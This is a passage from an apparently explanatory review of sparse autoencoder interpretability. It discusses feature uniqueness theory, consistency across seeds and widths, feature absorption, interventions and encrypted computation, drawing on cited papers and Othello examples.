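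An SAE can still find different features in the two models, because the map can change the lengths of directions. In the earlier example with features $a$, $n$ and $x$ of strength 3, 2 and 1, an SAE with $\lambda = 3$ had latents for $a$ and $n$ but none for $x$. Suppose we stretch the direction for $x$ to three times its length, shrink the direction for $a$ to a third, and adjust the output weights to compensate. The model's outputs stay exactly the same, but the SAE now has latents for $x$ and $n$ and none for $a$.

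The theorem does not apply to Li's Othello network, which has 512-dimensional activations but only about 60 output scores. About 450 dimensions of the final layer have no effect on the scores, so two such networks could make identical predictions and still differ in what a probe can read from that layer.

### The theory of atomic features

The strongest case for a privileged description comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They begin with the linear representation hypothesis in a precise form. The model has $M$ features, at most $K$ of them are active on any input, and the activation is exactly

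$$h(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i ,$$

where $z_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$, which is never negative, and $a_i$ is its direction. They also assume that there is a constant $\gamma > 0$ such that

$$\lVert A v \rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert$$

for every vector $v$ with at most $2K$ non-zero entries, where $A$ is the matrix of all the directions. This guarantees that two different lists of strengths never produce the same activation. The difference between two lists with $K$ entries each has at most $2K$ entries, and the inequality prevents its image from being zero.

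Their uniqueness theorem needs one more assumption, which they call richness. Roughly, every set of $K$ features must occur together in the data, with strengths that vary freely. Suppose that some other dictionary also describes every activation exactly. It must then be the same dictionary in a different order if it meets any of these conditions:

- it uses fewer features per input;
- it has the same total number of features and uses the same number per input;
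- it has fewer features in total and uses less than twice as many per input.

A smaller vocabulary therefore at least doubles the length of some descriptions. Peng and colleagues compare this to a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". That person would then need two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", to describe a tree on its own.

The theorem relies heavily on the richness assumption. For instance, it needs richness to exclude the "blue square" latents that sparsity favoured earlier, because a single latent cannot match every combination of blueness and squareness if the two vary independently in strength. But if each feature is either on or off, the strengths take only a few values and the assumption fails. It also fails when two features exclude each other, like "mine" and "yours" on the same square, or when one implies the other, like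 "French" and "Romance language". The theorem therefore does not cover a network that encodes an Othello board with yes-or-no features.

The theorem shows what follows if the model's activations decompose into atomic features. It does not prove that such features exist, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a sceptic could treat such a strong conclusion as evidence against the hypothesis.

### From atoms to autoencoders

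Real SAEs are probably smaller than $M$, and they reconstruct activations only approximately. A further theorem, the recovery principle, covers this case. Number the features from most to least frequent, and let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active. If a dictionary has $m$ latents, allows the right number of active latents and comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible error, it recovers every feature with

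$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j ,$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $m$ or $M$. The sum is the total frequency of all the features that rank below the top $m$. As the dictionary grows, the sum shrinks, and the list of guaranteed features extends further down the ranking.

If feature frequencies fall as $1/i^2$, the number of features the theorem guarantees an SAE will recover grows only as $\sqrt m$, so making the dictionary a hundred times larger raises that number tenfold. In the paper's simulations, SAEs recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees.

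The recovery principle also requires that each feature sometimes occur without each of the others. It therefore does not apply to features that always occur together, such as "black" and "mine" in data from Black's turns alone.

For nested features, the paper proves a separate version of the principle, which guarantees latents that fire on the right inputs but not latents with the right directions. In the earlier notation for "Romance language" and "French",

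$$G\,g + S\,s = (G + \mu S)\,g + S\,(s - \mu g)$$

for any $\mu \ge 0$. All these descriptions are equally sparse, and their latents fire on the same sentences. They differ in how strongly the general latent fires on French sentences and in the direction of the French latent.

Setting $\mu = -1$ gives the description that causes absorption, because $G - S$ is the remainder $R$. Peng and colleagues exclude it by assuming that the specific feature can be stronger than the general one, which would sometimes make $G - S$ negative, and a latent cannot be negative. If the features are yes-or-no, $G - S$ is never negative, and the absorbed description remains possible. Whether the theory rules out absorption therefore depends on how feature strengths vary in actual models.

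### Tests on embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, two models that turn a text into a single vector for uses such as search. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on the vectors for 90 million texts.

The theory predicts that many features in a small SAE reappear in every larger one. For SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the directions in the Gemini model and 69.4% in the Nemotron model had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in all five larger SAEs. When the researchers matched latents by their values instead, 59.7% had a match in all five for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron.

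SAEs trained on different data should also share features. Pairs of SAEs with 16,384 latents shared 26% to 59% of their directions when trained on different datasets, such as Wikipedia-based texts and texts from other sources. For principal components from the same datasets, most pairs shared no directions and no pair shared more than 15%, so similarity between the datasets cannot fully explain the SAEs' overlap.

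Finally, large SAEs should recover general and specific features together. The team tested this with labels for word beginnings, cities and biological species. Average recovery was best at 65,536 or 131,072 latents at every level of generality. The table shows how often the best latents for "begins with *a*" in the Gemini model fired on words with three particular beginnings.

| Number of latents | Words in *ab-* | Words in *ap-* | Words in *as-* |
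|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, separate latents for *ab-*, *ap-* and *as-* seem to have replaced the general feature, and it returns in the largest SAE. However, the number of active latents also rose with width, from 32 in the narrow SAEs to 128 in the widest. When the team allowed the narrow SAEs as many active latents as the widest, the general feature no longer seemed to vanish at 2,048 latents, so too much sparsity is the more likely cause of its loss. This fits the theory's requirement of the right sparsity, but the feature's return in the largest SAE is poor evidence that greater width brings general features back.

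Features persist across widths and datasets, which supports the theory by making it less likely that the latents are accidents of a particular dictionary or text collection. But all the SAEs used TopK training, so a preference built into that method could reappear in every one. There was less overlap between the two models. With dictionaries of 131,072 latents, about 11,000 (8%) in one model had a match in the other with a correlation of at least 0.7.

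Using embedding models also leaves the third premise of the argument untested, because an embedding model's final output is the vector, and there are no later layers that could read it. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the internal activations of language models as a natural next step.

### Different seeds, different latents

If an SAE finds the model's own description, a second SAE that differs only in its random starting weights should find it too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two such SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on a layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired the latents one to one to maximize average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity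 of at least 0.7 for both. Only 42% of the latents met this standard. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unshared latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatically generated description scored 0.865 out of 1. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on fragments of words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but does not provide a universal list of the model's features.

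The atomic theory can explain part of this. Its guarantee covers only the most frequent features, which make up a smaller share of a larger dictionary, and Paulo and Belrose did find less overlap between wider SAEs. The latents that fired most often tended to be shared by all nine SAEs, and the rarest by none. But many unshared latents fired more often than shared ones, which is harder to reconcile with a theory in which frequency determines recovery.

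Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that the inconsistency is avoidable and that researchers should report it routinely. They pair the latents of two SAEs in the same way but then average the absolute cosine similarities over all pairs. For TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M, the average was about 0.80. It rose from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most frequent. Pairs with more similar directions also had more similar interpretations. When a language model rated how well the descriptions of paired latents agreed, the group with the most similar directions averaged 8.3 out of 10 and the group with the least similar averaged 1.7.

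The two results do not directly contradict each other, because 0.80 is an average and 42% is a share. The SAEs also differed in width and in where in the model they were trained, and Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest consistency. However, Song's team found TopK SAEs more consistent than standard ReLU ones, while Paulo and Belrose found the opposite.

SAEs can be inconsistent with each other and still be accurate. Song's team trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data with 80 true features. The true features matched latents in each SAE with an average similarity of 0.95, but the similarity between two SAEs was only 0.77. With twice as many latents as features, each SAE could learn a different set of latents that matched the features well.

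Consistency does not show that an SAE has found the model's own description either. For the nested features in the earlier example, the sparsity penalty always favours "Romance but not French" over "Romance", so SAEs trained with different seeds could agree perfectly on the absorbed description. A high consistency score is evidence that a method reliably recovers one description, but the reason may be the method's own bias towards that description.

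Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, separate stable latents from unstable ones more systematically. Across several models, layers and types of SAE, stable latents carried most of the information that matters for reconstruction and the model's predictions. Unstable latents mostly responded to rare details of wording, and each had little effect. As a group, however, they lay in subspaces that recurred from one run to the next. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that different seeds often produce different axes for the same region, rather than noise.

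This resembles the choice between pairing "French" with "Romance language" and pairing it with "Romance but not French". Both pairs span the same plane, so comparing planes would show perfect agreement, while comparing directions would show two different dictionaries. In such cases the plane may be the model's own even if neither pair of axes is.

### Latents made of other latents

SAE size raises a further problem, because latents in large SAEs often look like combinations of latents in small ones. Leask and Bussmann moved latents between SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on one layer of GPT-2. Adding latents unlike any in the smaller SAE tended to reduce its reconstruction error, so the smaller SAE had missed some information. Adding latents that closely resembled existing ones tended to increase the error, because its reconstruction then included the same information twice.

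Some latents in the larger SAE resembled several in the smaller one. To break them into components, the team trained another SAE on the directions of 49,152 latents. A latent for Albert Einstein was roughly a sum of components for scientists, famous people, Germany, words starting with a capital E and a few other things. On average, four components described each latent, and together they explained 55% of the variance in the directions. Given descriptions of a latent's components, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

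These results are evidence against the idea that each latent is an indivisible unit, but they are weaker evidence about the network itself. The remaining 45% of the variance could include something specific to Einstein, and Einstein might function as a unit in the network even if his direction lies close to the one for scientists. Leask and Bussmann also note that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

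Peng and colleagues answer that such combinations, which they call molecules, appear when an SAE has too few latents or allows too few to be active at once, and that they should break up into atoms as SAEs grow. As evidence, they report that the median cosine similarity between latents for different word beginnings was 0.144 in an SAE with 32,768 latents and 0.008 in one with 131,072, as if the larger SAE had separated out a shared component. They also decompose latents from smaller SAEs into atoms, but they use the largest SAE's latents as stand-ins for the atoms, so the decomposition cannot show that those latents are indivisible.

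Even a fixed dictionary can give two explanations of a single activation, as *Standard SAEs might be incoherent* argues. Suppose that a dictionary has latents for blue squares, red circles, blue circles and red squares, and that each direction is the sum of a colour and a shape. Then

$$d_{\text{blue square}} + d_{\text{red circle}} = d_{\text{blue circle}} + d_{\text{red square}} .$$

A picture with a blue square and a red circle gives the same activation as one with a blue circle and a red square. Both explanations use two latents, and if all four directions have the same length, they also have the same L1 penalty. An encoder will output one of them, but the loss doesn't favor the right one. The atomic theory excludes this case by assuming that no two sparse lists of strengths give the same activation, but a trained SAE may not satisfy that assumption.

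### What interventions add

Since recovery alone cannot show that a model uses a description, researchers turn to interventions. In the toy example of coextensive features, every activation was $(0,0)$ or $(1,1)$, with colour as the first coordinate and ownership as the second. Suppose that three models share these activations, but the later layers of the first output the colour coordinate, those of the second output the ownership coordinate, and those of the third output the average of the two. The models behave identically on the data, so any score based on the data is the same for all three. Intervening by adding $(1,0)$ to an activation, however, changes the first model's output by 1, the second's by 0 and the third's by 0.5.

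Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this result. If an edit moves activations in a direction in which the observed activations do not vary, the observations are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. This applies to correlations, statistical tests and the weights of linear probes. Predicting the effect requires knowing how the model responds, for example from the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with the activation.

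They compared the two kinds of evidence on four combinations of language model and SAE. When switching off a single latent changed the output, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, and probes did so in only 17% to 35%. The probes' figures are below 50% partly because a probe that reads only the last token predicts no change for a latent that fires only on earlier tokens. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the latent that a statistical method had ranked first hardly changed this probability, while switching off the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

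Probes may not always fail as badly as they did in these experiments. Guo and colleagues computed them within groups of at most eleven similar prompts, whose activations vary in at most ten dimensions, so almost every edit moved the activations outside the observed range. The gap might be smaller with more varied data, but the proof gives no reason to expect it to vanish.

Interventions can also mislead, because a strong edit can mask the effects of other causes, as Lampinen and colleagues point out. In a network with directions for both colour and ownership, a large push along the "mine" direction might determine the predicted moves by itself, even though colour normally contributes to them. The experiment would show that the network uses ownership, but the researcher might wrongly infer that it uses nothing else.

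### Edits to equivalent descriptions

Some equivalent descriptions predict the same result for every possible edit. For example, subtracting $s$ from the activation of a French sentence, $b + g + s$, leaves $b + g$. If the features are "Romance language" and "French", this edit switches off "French" and leaves "Romance language" on. If they are "Romance but not French" and "French", it switches off "French" and switches on "Romance but not French". Both descriptions predict that the model will treat the sentence like a Spanish one. The translation between them is linear, so it holds for any edited activation, and no experiment on the model can favour one over the other.

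The choice of description affects only which edits count as simple. A researcher who switches off the French latent of an SAE with absorption subtracts $g + s$ instead of $s$, which also removes the information that the sentence is in a Romance language.

Colour and ownership are different, because translating between them involves an XOR with the turn. The Othello edits changed a disc's owner and colour together, so they could not separate the two descriptions. An edit to the turn alone could, since the legal moves depend only on who owns which disc. If the later layers compute the legal moves from ownership, this edit should leave the predictions unchanged, but if they compute them from colour and turn, the network should predict the other player's moves. The result would be clear only if the edit did not disturb the board representation and the later layers used the turn for nothing else.

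### Computation on encrypted data

Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption to show how far a computation can diverge from what a researcher can read. It is a form of encryption that allows a computer to work with data without decrypting them. A very simple scheme hides a bit $a$ by combining it with a random key bit $k$, as $a \oplus k$. If $b$ has the key $l$, then

$$(a \oplus k) \oplus (b \oplus l) = (a \oplus b) \oplus (k \oplus l),$$

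so a computer that knows neither key can compute the encrypted XOR of $a$ and $b$. Full homomorphic encryption extends this to any calculation made up of additions and multiplications. Every intermediate result is encrypted, and decrypting it gives the corresponding result of the original computation.

An Othello program could work out its moves from encrypted disc colours and also store the ownership of each disc in plain form, without ever using it. A linear probe would recover ownership perfectly but would not recover colour at all, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the program uses ownership. Editing ownership would expose this mistake, because the moves would not change. But it would not lead the researcher to colour, which has no readable direction to edit.

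No one suggests that ordinary networks encrypt their activations. Lampinen and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical purposes, and suggest that similar constraints may push brains and artificial networks towards simpler formats. It is not known how strong this pressure is or whether it applies to every feature a network uses.

### Whether networks have discrete features

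The argument assumes that a network contains separate features and that the only question is which ones. Paulo and Belrose doubt this and prefer to see feature discovery as a search for useful ways to divide the space of activations into categories, which one can then divide further.

Circular arrangements illustrate Leask and Bussmann's doubt. They cite work on GPT-2 in which a group of SAE latents arranges the days of the week in a circle. Two coordinates, $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, locate a point on the circle, but any other pair of perpendicular axes would work as well. Rotating the axes by ten degrees gives a new pair of features, each a weighted sum of the old ones. Each pair can be defined from the other, a linear probe can recover both, and neither need have a special role in the network. It would therefore be more accurate to say that the network represents the circle than that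 it represents any particular pair of axes.

Peng and colleagues think curved shapes are compatible with atomic features. They show that a curve can arise from separate features whose strengths rise and fall together, and they found small sets of latents that reproduce curved arrangements of dates and colours. However, enough short straight pieces can approximate any smooth curve, so a good reconstruction from a few latents does not show that the network built the curve from separate features.
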